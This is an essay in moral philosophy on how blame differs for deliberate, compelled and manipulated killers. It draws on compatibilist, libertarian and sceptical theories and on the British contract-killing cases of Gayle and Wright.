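# Deliberate, compelled and manipulated wrongdoing: how moral responsibility differs

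## What responsibility, blame and determinism mean

A person is morally responsible for an act when others may rightly praise or blame him for it. Philosophers have mostly discussed moral responsibility together with free will. Many think a person deserves blame only for what was up to him, and it is not obvious that anything is up to anyone if the past and the laws of nature already settle what everyone will do. Criminal courts face a narrower version of the problem whenever a defendant pleads insanity or duress.

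In three separate cases, a man walks up to a stranger in a car park and shoots him dead. The first man does it for money. The second has lost contact with reality in a psychotic illness and is certain that the stranger is about to murder his children. The third has a device in his brain, which someone at a distance uses to steer his thinking until shooting the stranger seems to him the thing to do. Most people would blame the hired killer a great deal and the psychotic man little or not at all, and they would hesitate over the man with the device. Do the three differ in the blame they deserve, and if so by how much? Would they still differ if it turned out that the hired killer's choice also had causes going back to before his birth?

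Each of them caused a death, so the difference can't lie in what they caused. Causing something is causal responsibility, which settles little about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He may be blameless even though he caused it. A small child can also cause a disaster without being the kind of person we blame at all.

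Moral responsibility may come in two senses, which the American philosopher Gary Watson separated in 1996 and Levy summarises in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. An act is attributable to a person when it expresses who she is and what she values. She is accountable for it when others may fairly sanction her for it. Watson was answering Susan Wolf, who had complained that it is superficial to trace a bad act to someone's "real self" if a traumatic childhood made that self. Watson disagreed, because others learn something important about a person from cruelty that flows from her values, however she acquired them. But he granted that accountability raises a question of fairness, so a terrible upbringing might reduce what others can demand of a person without making the act any less hers.

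On any ordinary view, the hired killer is responsible in both senses. The psychotic killer acted out of love for his children and a false belief, so his act doesn't seem to show contempt for human life. The man with the device is a harder case. The thinking took place in his head, but the killing seems to express the attitudes of whoever controlled the device.

Moritz Schlick, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking whom to punish or reward to improve behaviour. On this view, the hired killer is responsible and a person in the grip of a delusion is not, because prison deters people like the killer but not people with such delusions. R. Jay Wallace objected that blame is a response to a past wrong and is directed at the person who did it, whereas a policy of improving behaviour could target anyone whom blame might influence. In odd circumstances,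 such a policy could even favour blaming someone known to be innocent.

Schlick's account leaves out basic desert. A person deserves blame in the basic sense if he deserves it simply for doing what he did while knowing its moral status, and not because blaming him has good effects. Determinism may threaten this kind of desert, but threats of prison could still deter people if determinism were true. Derk Pereboom rejects desert-based blame but would keep some blaming practices because they protect victims, repair relationships and improve character.

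### Justification, excuse, exemption and mitigation

Much of the modern discussion goes back to Strawson's (1962) lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson put punishment aside at first and looked at what people feel toward one another: gratitude, resentment, forgiveness, hurt feelings. He called these feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do. If someone steps on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way. Strawson thought resentment reflects a demand that other people show a reasonable degree of goodwill, or at least no malice. Philosophers now use "quality of will" for the regard or disregard that an agent (the person acting) expresses in an act.

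Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, illustrates the point with an example in which someone steps on your toe on a crowded bus. It hurts badly, and you are understandably angry. The same example can illustrate the four main ways of escaping or reducing blame.

Suppose the man trod on your foot while lunging to catch a child who was falling out of the door. He has a justification, because in the circumstances he did nothing wrong. If he stepped on a coat on the floor and had no way of knowing that your foot was under it, he has an excuse. He did something to you that people ought not to do, but he is not to blame. A three-year-old who stamps on feet for fun is exempt. She meant to do it, but nobody can demand the same regard from a three-year-old as from an adult. Now suppose the man had sat up for two nights beside his dying mother and barged past without looking. He could have looked,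 so you may still resent what he did, but less, because his exhaustion mitigates it.

Strawson sorted such pleas a little differently. He grouped excuses and justifications together, so "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" sit alongside "It was the only way". These pleas change one's view of the injury but leave the man an ordinary member of the moral community. Pleas such as "He's only a child" or "His mind has been systematically perverted" change one's view of the man. Watson later named the two kinds "excuses" and "exemptions". People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone in the second group, seeing him as somebody to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". They may fear him, pity him, fight him or even love him in some ways, but they can't resent him or quarrel with him.

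Strawson admitted that the contrast was crude. Parents spend years somewhere between the two attitudes toward their children, and anyone can take the objective attitude toward a normal adult for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of dealing with him.

Strawson gave only a few lines to one small group of pleas: that a man "wasn't himself", that he had lately been under great strain, or that he was acting on an idea planted under hypnosis. He said that people do not resent the man he is for what was done by the man he is not, "or at least we shall feel less". This fits the exhausted passenger reasonably well, but it fits the hypnotised man poorly, because he was not tired or upset but carrying out somebody else's instruction. The gunman with the device is a similar case, and Strawson's remark gives little help with either.

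### Determinism and the consequence argument

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, defines it more exactly as the thesis that a complete description of the world at any one instant, together with the laws of physics, logically implies the description of the world at any other instant. Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, gives a looser picture. If determinism is true and God rolled history back to noon on 11 March 1893 and let it run again, the same two world wars would follow in every detail, and President Kennedy would die in Dallas.

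Determinism is not fatalism. As Ayer pointed out in *Freedom and Necessity* (1954), people's actions are causes as well as effects, so if they acted differently, the future would be different too. Nobody knows that determinism is true. Most physicists think quantum mechanics is indeterministic, but many philosophers and scientists suspect that human beings, like digital computers, are deterministic for all practical purposes.

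The best-known reason for thinking that determinism would rob people of free will is the consequence argument, which van Inwagen did most to develop. In plain steps it goes:

1. Nobody has any say over what happened before he was born, or over what the laws of nature are.
2. If determinism is true, those past events and those laws together guarantee everything that he does.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody has any say over what he does.

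Van Inwagen gets from the premises to the conclusion by an explicit principle. If no one can do anything about some fact, and no one can do anything about its leading to a second fact, then no one can do anything about the second fact. For example, you can't do anything about the fact that the last dinosaur died long before your birth, or about the fact that if it did, you have never seen a live one. So you can't do anything about never having seen a live one. The principle seems hard to fault. Van Inwagen thinks that denying it would leave a great mystery, though he concedes that the obvious rule for adding speeds also seemed beyond dispute until Einstein showed it was false.

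Philosophers have resisted the conclusion in several ways. David Lewis argued in 1981 that having "no say over the laws" can mean two things. Nobody can break a law of nature the way one breaks a window. But even if the past determined that a man would keep his hand down, he might still have been able to raise it, in the sense that if he had raised it, the laws would have been slightly different. Others had earlier proposed that "he could have done otherwise" means only "he would have done otherwise if he had so chosen". This can be true in a deterministic world, but it can also be true of someone with an overwhelming compulsion, who could not have done otherwise.

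Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act even if he could not have done anything else, provided that he did it for his own reasons. If Frankfurt is right, the hired killer would still deserve blame even if determinism is true and, as van Inwagen argues, leaves no one able to act otherwise.

Three positions have come out of all this.

Compatibilism is the view that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true. Its defenders include the Stoics, Hobbes, Hume and Strawson. They hold that responsibility requires features such as choosing for reasons or showing good or ill will, which ordinary human conduct has even if determinism is true.

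Libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the view that responsibility is incompatible with determinism and that people sometimes act with an undetermined freedom that makes them responsible. Chance is a persistent problem for this view. If nothing settles whether an impulse in Jane's brain goes left, so that she confesses a lie, or right, so that she keeps quiet, it is hard to see how the outcome is up to her. Some libertarians answer that Jane herself, not an event inside her, causes the decision. Van Inwagen, though not a compatibilist, describes this as explaining one mystery by another.

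Responsibility scepticism is the view that no one ever deserves blame or praise in the basic sense, whether or not determinism is true. A sceptic can accept both van Inwagen's argument about determinism and the worry about chance, and conclude that the hired killer could not deserve blame, however the world was.

### Four kinds of compulsion

People say that a determined agent "had to" do what he did, which makes determinism sound like compulsion. But they use the same phrase about at least four quite different people.

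A cashier empties the till because a man is pointing a pistol at her. The threat succeeds because her mind is working normally. Ayer noticed that someone in her position can still choose, since she can refuse and be shot. He nevertheless counts her as compelled, because the gunman has made refusing worse for her than obeying, and as blameless, because no one could reasonably expect her to refuse.

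Ayer's kleptomaniac may deliberate and resolve not to steal, but he will steal regardless, because he acts from a desire he cannot master. An ordinary thief who resolved to stop could do so.

The psychotic gunman can carry out his decisions, but he makes them with a mistaken grasp of the world. Strawson wrote of people whose "picture of reality is pure fantasy". Such a person acts with impaired reason even when his hand is steady and his plan is clever.

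One person can also control another. Ayer describes a man so used to obeying someone that he no longer decides whether to do what that person wants. Hypnosis or the device in the brain would be more drastic examples. The controlled man may feel no pressure and hold no mad beliefs. His case is different because he carries out another person's purpose.

These kinds of wrongdoing can overlap, since a hypnotist could plant a desire that nobody could resist. They are still distinct, because each can occur without the others.

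An agent can be determined without being compelled in any of the usual ways. Van Inwagen's 1975 paper describes a judge who can spare a condemned criminal by raising his hand at a certain moment. No one has tied him up or pressured him, he is not drugged or hypnotised, and he is psychologically normal. He deliberates calmly and keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies. If determinism is true, the state of the world before the judge's birth, together with the laws of nature, already guaranteed that he would keep it down. Ayer suspected that the word "determinism" misleads people by suggesting that someone arranged what happens, which the thesis does not claim. Strawson argued that determinism could not imply that everybody is deluded or lacks a moral sense, because abnormality can't be the universal condition.

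That is a good reply to anyone who thinks determinism is just a kind of universal kleptomania. But van Inwagen designed the judge example to support the opposite conclusion. He argues that even this man could not have raised his hand if determinism is true. Paul Russell similarly argued against Strawson that determinism could undermine blame without making everyone abnormal, if it showed that normal people lack some capacity that blame requires.

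So the dispute is about why the four kinds of compulsion excuse people, when they do. Each may excuse through its own defect, such as a will that resolutions cannot move or a false picture of the world. Determinism involves no such defect, so on this view it excuses nobody. Or all four may excuse for the same reason, for instance because the agent could do nothing else, or because the real source of the act lay outside him. Determinism would then excuse the hired killer too. The cashier had an alternative, though a terrible one, and is still blameless, which is some evidence that a lack of alternatives isn't what excuses people in every case. But it may still be one of several ways to escape blame.

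Ayer raised an objection to his own view by asking why a person should count as free when one sort of cause necessitates his act but unfree when another sort does. He answered that only a special sort of cause takes away freedom, such as kleptomania or a pistol held to the head. An incompatibilist can agree that people draw the line there and still ask what makes those causes special.

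## The hired killer

A hired killer isn't coerced or deluded, and he has no device in his brain. He seems to deserve blame for what he does if anyone does, so philosophers who believe in responsibility have to explain what he has that the kleptomaniac and the hypnotised man lack. They usually call it control, but they disagree about what control is. Responsibility sceptics think nobody has the kind of control that would make them deserve blame.

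### Gayle and Wright

In March 2010 Gulistan Subasi, a 26-year-old who had moved to Turkey, was briefly back in London to see her son. Santre Sanchez Gayle, a 15-year-old who had never met her, went to the Hackney flat where she was staying. He rested a sawn-off shotgun on the front gate and shot her in the chest when she opened the door. According to The Independent's *Life for 'ruthless' teenage hitman*, he expected £2,000 for the killing and got £200. He was convicted after boasting to another youth.

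In May 2011 Judge Stephen Kramer sentenced Gayle to life with a minimum of 20 years. Izak Billy, the 22-year-old who had recruited him, got life with a minimum of 22 years. The jury acquitted the man prosecutors accused of ordering the murder, and Kramer said it was not possible to tell who was behind it. Laville (2011), in *Contract killers as young as 15 recruited to do drug syndicates’ dirty work*, reported that London gangs were hiring boys through middlemen so that nothing would connect the gang to the gunman.

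In his remarks to Gayle, Kramer said that the security camera had caught the "chillingly deliberate and cold-blooded way" in which Gayle went about the killing. But he also called Gayle easily led and immature, and said that others had cynically used him and that Gayle had been trying to impress an older man.

Orville Wright, a 26-year-old former legal clerk, agreed to kill a woman for £4,000, with another £1,000 if he did it right. The Independent's *Hit-man who took pity on female victim gets two years in prison* (1998) reports that Wright broke into Theresa Pitkin's flat in north London, wearing a balaclava and carrying a knife. She thought he was going to rape her, but he told her that he had a contract to kill her. She kept him talking until he said he could not go through with it. A jury convicted him of aggravated burglary with intent to cause grievous bodily harm, and the judge reduced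 his sentence to two and a half years because the case was so unusual. Pitkin and her mother forgave Wright and offered to buy him a ticket home to Jamaica.

Both men appear in research by criminologists at Birmingham City University, who collected reports of 27 contract killings by 36 killers for *The British Hitman* (2014). The average fee was £15,180 and the highest £100,000, according to the university's *Shadowy World of Britain's Discount Hitmen Revealed in New Study* (2014). The researchers classed Gayle as a "novice" and Wright as a "dilettante", a type who takes a contract to get out of money trouble and may show little enthusiasm or skill.

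In a follow-up study, *Becoming a Hitman*, Wilson and Rahman (2015) looked at how such people "reframe" a victim so that they can bring themselves to kill. Birmingham City University's *Hitmen bury their feelings for a successful 'hit'* (2015) applies the idea to both cases. In its account, Gayle fired before Subasi could become a person to him, whereas Wright started a conversation. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred each man's detachment largely from whether he went through with the killing, so it should not be treated as a separately measured cause of the outcome.

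### Acting on one's own desires

Hume thought control required little. In 1748 he defined liberty as the power to act or not, depending on what one wills, and said everyone has it except prisoners in chains. Gayle had this power, since he would have stayed at home that night if he had chosen to. Hume also thought blame depends on causes, because an act is over in a moment and reflects on a person only if something lasting in his character caused it. If nothing in Gayle's character had caused the shot, it would be hard to see why anyone should blame him for it.

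Ayer's version of this idea also rules out acts like the kleptomaniac's theft and choices made under compulsion. Gayle's shooting seems to be neither. Billy offered him money, but nothing in the judge's remarks suggests that Billy threatened him.

A person can do what he wants even when something is wrong with his desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people whose desires come from brainwashing or mental illness may still act as they choose. A theory of control therefore has to say which desires count as the agent's own.

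In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt answered that people have desires about their desires. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a person's will as the desire that succeeds in moving him to act. It defines a second-order volition as a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. On this hierarchical view, a person acts freely when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

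Frankfurt illustrated the view with three drug addicts. The first hates his craving and doesn't want to act on it, but it drives him to take the drug anyway, so he doesn't take it of his own free will. The second has the same craving and no opinion about it. Frankfurt called him a wanton, someone who "does not care about his will" (quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*). The third couldn't resist the craving if he tried, but he is glad to have it and would want it back if it faded. Frankfurt held that this addict takes the drug freely and is responsible for taking it, even though he couldn't have done anything else.

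Wright, standing in the flat, presumably wanted the money and also wanted not to stab the woman who was talking to him. If he wanted to be moved by the second desire, he ended up with the will he wanted. Gayle's case is less clear. His boasting suggests that he was content with what had moved him, but a fifteen-year-old who wants to impress an older man may never have asked himself whether he wanted to be moved by that. Frankfurt counted very young children as wantons and allowed that a wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants, so Gayle's efficiency doesn't show whether he was one.

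In 1975, Gary Watson argued against the hierarchical view, saying that a second-order desire is only another desire, so it isn't clear why it should represent what the person really wants. If it needs support from a third-order desire, that desire will need support too. Frankfurt replied that a person can identify with a desire decisively, and that once he does, no further question remains. Watson focused on what a person values rather than on the levels of his desires.

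Susan Wolf's objection is about where a person's will comes from. In her 1987 example, a cruel dictator raises his son JoJo to be like him, and JoJo grows up torturing and imprisoning people and wholeheartedly wanting to be the sort of man who does. He passes Frankfurt's test, but Wolf thinks it may be unfair to blame him, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Gayle also had a bad start. Schools had expelled him, and a half-brother and a cousin were already serving life for murder. Unlike JoJo, though, he lived among people who thought murder was wrong, and there is no sign that he was incapable of learning it from them.

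### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that responsibility depends mainly on whether the process behind an act is sensitive to reasons. They start from Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black. Black wants Jones to do something and will interfere with his thinking if he shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza say he has guidance control, meaning that he steers his own behaviour even though he has no alternative.

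It would be odd to call Jones himself responsive to reasons, because Black would make him do the same thing whatever reasons came up. Fischer and Ravizza therefore looked at the *mechanism* that actually produced the act, which in Jones's case was ordinary deliberation. They asked whether that mechanism, without Black's interference, would have led to a different act if there had been a good reason to refuse. A hypnotist's command would have produced the same behaviour whatever the reasons were, so someone acting on it isn't responsible.

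How responsive must the mechanism be? A mechanism that always followed the best reasons would never do wrong, so demanding that much would let every wrongdoer off. Demanding only that some reason or other would have stopped the agent is too lax. A gunman who would call off the job for one police car outside, but not for three, does respond to a reason, but he has no grip on how reasons fit together. Fischer and Ravizza settled on moderate reasons-responsiveness, which treats two capacities differently:

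- Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons. The mechanism must recognise them in an intelligible pattern, so that if one reason is enough, a stronger one is enough too. Some of the reasons it can recognise have to be moral ones.
- Reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. Here it suffices that the mechanism would have reacted to at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise, in some possible situation.

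Fischer and Ravizza defended the low bar for reactivity by arguing that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele's counterexample is a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he stays home during his daughter's wedding next door, though he would leave if the house caught fire. He would react to one reason, yet it seems harsh to say that he had control over missing the wedding. Later philosophers have treated responsiveness as a matter of degree, which fits his case better.

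The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza thought that people come to own their mechanisms by taking responsibility for them, usually while growing up. A child learns to see herself as someone whose choices make a difference, and comes to accept that other people can fairly resent or thank her for what she does. She has to believe both on suitable evidence. Taking responsibility is part of a person's history, so an agent who got her way of deliberating ready-made from somebody else wouldn't meet this condition.

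Wright looks like a textbook example of someone who responds to reasons. He had taken the job and picked up the knife, but a frightened woman with three children gave him a reason to stop, and he did. If he had stabbed her after deliberating in the same way, Fischer and Ravizza could have said that the process reacted to reasons and that he was responsible.

Wright told the court that he had only ever gone to warn Pitkin. If that was true, he never changed his mind. The jury evidently didn't believe him, since it found that he meant to do her serious harm, but it didn't have to decide whether he meant to kill her. Everybody in court said that he "lost his nerve", but that doesn't explain why he stopped. He may have seen that killing her would be monstrous, which is a moral reason, or feared prison, which is a selfish one. If he simply panicked, he probably didn't respond to a reason at all.

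We can't infer much about Gayle from this, because he is a different person and never had the conversation. Perhaps he would have stopped too if Subasi had spoken to him. Perhaps he would have seen every reason to stop and fired anyway, in which case he was receptive to reasons but didn't react to them on that occasion. Fischer and Ravizza could still hold him responsible. On their account, he would be excused if he were unable to see the reasons. He plainly understood reasons of self-interest, because while awaiting trial he wrote to a fellow prisoner that the evidence was only circumstantial and that his barrister should be able to "rip it open". The evidence doesn't show whether he understood that Subasi's life was a reason not to shoot, although most fifteen-year-olds would.

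Wright's case also doesn't prove that either man could have done otherwise in his actual circumstances. If determinism is true, then given everything that had happened up to that evening, including what Pitkin said, Wright was going to stop and Gayle was going to shoot. Responsiveness is about what a person would do if the reasons were different, and van Inwagen would say this is irrelevant.

R. Jay Wallace reached a similar theory in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) by asking when blame is fair. Blaming someone means holding him to a demand, and it's unfair to hold a person to demands he has no power to meet. According to Wallace, a person can be fairly blamed only if he has reflective self-control, which is the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and to govern his behaviour by them.

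Wallace had in mind general powers, which people keep when they aren't using them. A woman who speaks French can still speak it while she is reading a Spanish newspaper. In the same way, Gayle could have had the power to be moved by the value of a stranger's life on the night he ignored it. Wallace argued that determinism doesn't take such powers away, because it doesn't make people unable to understand moral reasons or generally unable to act on them. An incompatibilist will ask, if it is unfair to blame a person who lacks the power altogether, why is it fair to blame someone who has it but, given the past and the laws of nature, could not have used it this time? Wallace answers that the excuses we actually accept never rest on that fact alone. I find it hard to see how either side could persuade the other, since they disagree about what fairness requires.

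### Choices that nothing settles beforehand

Robert Kane has given the best-developed libertarian account that needs no special kind of causation. His theory is event-causal, meaning a person's reasons and efforts cause her choices, as compatibilists also believe, but some of this causation is indeterministic.

Kane allows that some free acts are determined. Someone whose character makes it inevitable that he will refuse a bribe may deserve credit for refusing, so long as he helped to make his character. He did so through what Kane calls self-forming actions, which happen when a person is torn between two options and has strong reasons for both. Kane's example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley and wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. Kane supposes that the conflict creates indeterminacy in her brain, so that it isn't settled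 which effort will succeed. Either way, she will have chosen for her own reasons, and the choice will shape her character.

Wright in the flat could easily be such a case. He had a reason to go through with it and a reason not to, and he was undecided long enough to have a conversation. Gayle seems not to have hesitated, so Kane would have to look for earlier self-forming choices, perhaps when Gayle first started running with a gang or when he said yes to Billy. A boy of fifteen has had few years to form his own character, so on this theory he seems less responsible than an older man would be.

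The best-known objection, the luck objection, sharpens the worry about chance that Jane's confession raised. Suppose God rewinds the world to the moment before Wright decides and replays it a thousand times. If the choice is undetermined, Wright will spare Pitkin in some replays and kill her in others, though his character, reasons and effort are the same in all of them. Whether he spares her or kills her then looks like a matter of luck, and it is strange to blame him in one case and not the other because of luck.

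Kane replied with the example of an assassin who aims a rifle at a prime minister. Undetermined events in the assassin's nervous system may jerk his arm and spoil the shot. If he hits his target anyway, nobody would excuse him on the ground that he might have missed, because he was trying to kill the man and succeeded. Kane thinks the same reasoning applies to the businesswoman, who is trying to make each of two choices while indeterminism interferes with both efforts. Whichever choice she makes, she has succeeded at something she was trying to do.

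This shows that chance in the process doesn't always remove responsibility. But the assassin decided to kill before chance played any part, and we blame him for that decision. In Wright's case, chance is involved in the decision itself. Kane's account also requires people to try to make two incompatible decisions at once, which is not how being torn usually feels. I don't think the reply fully answers the replay argument.

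Other libertarians appeal to agent causation, mentioned earlier in Jane's case. Roderick Chisholm argued in 1964 that a choice like Wright's would not be up to Wright if only earlier events caused it, or if nothing did. On this view, Wright himself must cause the choice for it to be up to him. Chisholm compared each of us, when we act, to a prime mover unmoved.

That would give the killer as much control as anyone could want. Critics doubt that the idea makes sense. C. D. Broad pointed out in the 1930s that a person exists long before making a decision, so the person's existence can't explain why the decision came at that moment rather than an hour earlier. It also isn't obvious that agent causation helps with luck. If the world were repeatedly rewound to the same moment, Wright the agent would cause mercy in some replays and a killing in others. Defenders such as Timothy O'Connor answer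 that this isn't luck, because for the agent, causing either outcome is exercising control.

### The sceptic's regress

Galen Strawson, Peter Strawson's son, thinks that the argument over determinism is a distraction, because ultimate responsibility is impossible either way. His argument, which he set out in a well-known paper of 1994, can be put as follows:

1. When you act for a reason, you do what you do because of the way you are.
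2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in the mental respects that matter.
3. To be responsible for the way you are, you must have chosen to be that way, and you must have chosen it for reasons, according to some preferences or values.
4. But then you must be responsible for having had those preferences and values, so you must have chosen them too, on the basis of earlier ones, and so on without end.

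Nobody has made an infinite series of choices. Gayle began as a small child who didn't choose his family, his temperament or his school. People do try to change themselves, but Galen Strawson says that the wish to change, and the ability to succeed at it, come from the way they already are. He adds that indeterminism can't make people responsible for what they are like, because they aren't responsible for the chance events that change them.

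The argument is valid, or close to it, so a defender of responsibility has to reject a premise. Most compatibilists reject the second. Fischer has compared the demand behind it to a demand for total control. My ability to raise my arm depends on the sun's not exploding, which isn't up to me, but it would be silly to conclude that I have no control over my arm. In the same way, Gayle might have controlled the shooting without controlling everything that made him who he was. The sceptic can reply that an upbringing can incline a person to murder, whereas the sun only allows him to act. Unlike these compatibilists, Kane accepts that people must be ultimate sources of what they do, and he tries to stop the regress with self-forming actions. The luck objection matters so much to him because, if those actions are matters of luck, he has no good reason to stop the regress there.

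Derk Pereboom's hard incompatibilism is a more piecemeal scepticism, which considers the possible sources of a killer's choice one at a time. If earlier events beyond the killer's control determined the choice, he isn't responsible for it in the basic desert sense. Pereboom defends this claim mainly with manipulation arguments, which later sections take up. If the choice was instead the undetermined result of the killer's desires and efforts, nothing about him settles which way it goes. Pereboom calls this the problem of the disappearing agent. He thinks that agent causation is coherent and would solve the problem, but he doubts that it exists. Physical laws, even probabilistic ones, fix how often each kind of brain event should happen in the long run. If agents were freely causing some of those events, it would be a wild coincidence if their choices always matched those frequencies.

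Pereboom would still lock Gayle up, and he compares this to quarantine. We confine people with a dangerous infection to protect others, but because they don't deserve to suffer, we owe them decent conditions and a cure if there is one. Such a system would have little reason to confine Wright, whose victim forgave him, if he was no longer a threat. Critics answer that the same reasoning could justify confining someone dangerous who has done nothing wrong, and releasing a murderer the day after his crime if he had become harmless. Many people regard the second result as a very serious objection to the theory. Sceptics think people react that way because they still believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

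### What the money adds

Suppose for now that the hired killer can deserve blame. Does he deserve more because he did it for money?

Payment doesn't excuse the hired killer. Unlike the cashier, who was threatened, a person who refuses an offer of £200 is no worse off than before. There may be exceptions, such as a father who takes a contract because he can't otherwise pay for his child's operation, but even then his need mitigates his responsibility, not the fee.

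The better argument that money aggravates a killing concerns the quality of the killer's will. *Differentiating contract killers* analysed press accounts of 75 contract killings, mostly in the United States. The typical crime was an ambush with a weapon that the killer had brought, followed by a quick exit. The study concluded that such killers value the money and not "the victim or the murder itself". Most murderers at least think that their victim matters, if only as someone to hate, but the hired killer values the victim's life less than a sum of money.

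I don't think payment in itself adds to a killer's blame. If Billy had offered nothing and Gayle had shot Subasi purely as a favour, the crime would have been no better. Gayle is to blame for taking another person's life for a reason that came nowhere near justifying it. The £200 fee can make the crime look worse, since a person who will kill for so little seems to put almost no value on a life, but it matters only as good evidence of how feeble his reason was.

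English law treats payment as an aggravating feature in its own right. When Kramer sentenced Gayle, the statutory starting point was 30 years for an adult who murdered for gain or with a gun, 15 for an ordinary murder by an adult, and 12 for anyone under 18. Gayle's 20 years fell between the starting points for a child and for an adult contract killer.

### Youth and lack of moral feeling

People are less inclined to blame a fifteen-year-old than a man of forty, and the theories offer several reasons for this. A boy may be able to recognise moral reasons but be worse at acting on them when an older friend is watching. He has also had less time to form or reconsider his character. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), which ended the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, the US Supreme Court similarly reasoned that young people are impulsive and more vulnerable to pressure from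 others, and that their characters are not yet fixed.

None of these makes Gayle exempt the way a three-year-old is. The detective on the case said that Gayle "knew what he was doing". He seems to have been responsible for a murder but less to blame for it than Billy would have been had Billy fired the gun, though nobody knows how much less.

The detective also remarked on Gayle's lack of remorse. People usually think worse of a killer who feels nothing for his victim, but a person who can't feel such things may have something wrong with him, which raises the question of whether he is less to blame. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion and an absence of guilt, and clinicians usually measure it with a 20-item checklist devised by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. Nothing in the court reports suggests that anyone found Gayle to be a psychopath.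 A fifteen-year-old boy can be callous without having the condition, and calm can be a pose.

Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths understand morality. Even young children think that hitting someone would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class wouldn't be. In 1995 James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals similar questions, and the psychopaths largely failed to draw this distinction. They treated all the acts as seriously wrong, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove that incentive. They told American prisoners how many of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick those out. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did. So it is unsafe to assume that psychopaths can't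 tell right from wrong, although someone may be able to sort acts correctly without seeing why anyone should care.

If a psychopath can't grasp moral reasons, then Wallace has to exempt him, and so do Fischer and Ravizza, who built moral receptivity into their account for cases like this. Neil Levy has argued that such a person can fail to respect others without expressing the kind of disrespect that blame responds to, since he doesn't understand the norms he breaks. Matthew Talbert and other "attributionists" disagree. On their view, a killer who judges that his victim's life counts for nothing has clearly insulted her, whether or not he could have judged otherwise. Watson took an intermediate position, that the psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him but he isn't accountable for it. I think the attributionists are right that a killer can show contempt even if he couldn't have avoided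 it, but it is less clear that he can deserve punishment for it.

### The person who pays

Someone who wanted Subasi dead found Billy, and Billy found Gayle. Each person's blame need not be smaller because others were involved, since blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. The hirer can bear a great deal of blame without reducing the killer's.

Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that this is a mistake, and the philosopher Alex Kaiserman has since named it the pie fallacy. Suppose that two gunmen, acting independently, shoot the same man at the same instant, and that either bullet would have killed him. It would be absurd for each to claim only half the responsibility because the other was there. How responsible a person is depends on him, on the outcome and on the connection between the two. Other people matter only if they change one of those things, and Kaiserman thinks they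 sometimes do. If it took both bullets to kill the victim, each gunman only contributed to the death, and Kaiserman thinks each is then less responsible for it, though Zimmerman disagrees.

So the hirer's guilt doesn't by itself reduce the killer's. The hirer could reduce it by threatening the killer, drugging him or lying to him about what was in the gun. The killer would then be less to blame because he was terrified, out of control or ignorant, and he would be just as excusable if nobody had been at fault for his condition. The same reasoning applies to Kramer's remark that others had used Gayle. Billy's guilt doesn't reduce Gayle's, but Billy could use him because he was young and easily led, and those facts do count in Gayle's favour.

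*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) argues that a person can be fully to blame for a killing that someone else freely carries out. In its main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the lover of Omar, a violent robber, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting him to take revenge, and Omar does.

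Blomberg compares this with a version in which Stringer pulls the trigger himself. In both versions Stringer directly controls only a movement of his own body, his finger in one and his tongue in the other. He makes the movement because he intends and foresees that it will lead to Mouzone's death, and it does, in roughly the way he planned. Blomberg argues that if this is enough to make Stringer blameworthy for the death when a bullet comes in between, it is also enough when Omar comes in between. Omar is fully to blame as well. "Fully" means without excuse and in proportion to the harm each intended, so two people can both be fully to blame for one death.

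An obvious objection is that a hired killer, unlike a bullet, can change his mind, as happened in Pitkin's case. Blomberg grants that free agents often make a plan less reliable. But he thinks what matters is whether the hirer could foresee the result, and a gang boss giving an order may be surer of it than a bad shot with a pistol. Even if libertarians were right that the killer's choice was undetermined, that would not help the hirer, because the offer of money can still be among the causes of an undetermined choice.

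English law reaches the same conclusion with a cruder rule. Under an Act of 1861, anyone who procures a crime is liable to the same punishment as the person who commits it, which for murder means a life sentence. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, objects that such rules ignore how much each person did. For example, an American court found someone guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while he emptied a till. Kaiserman would convict people only of what they did, and create new offences of contributing to a harm, graded by the size of the contribution. On that approach the hirer may be only partly responsible for the death, whereas Blomberg holds him fully to blame.

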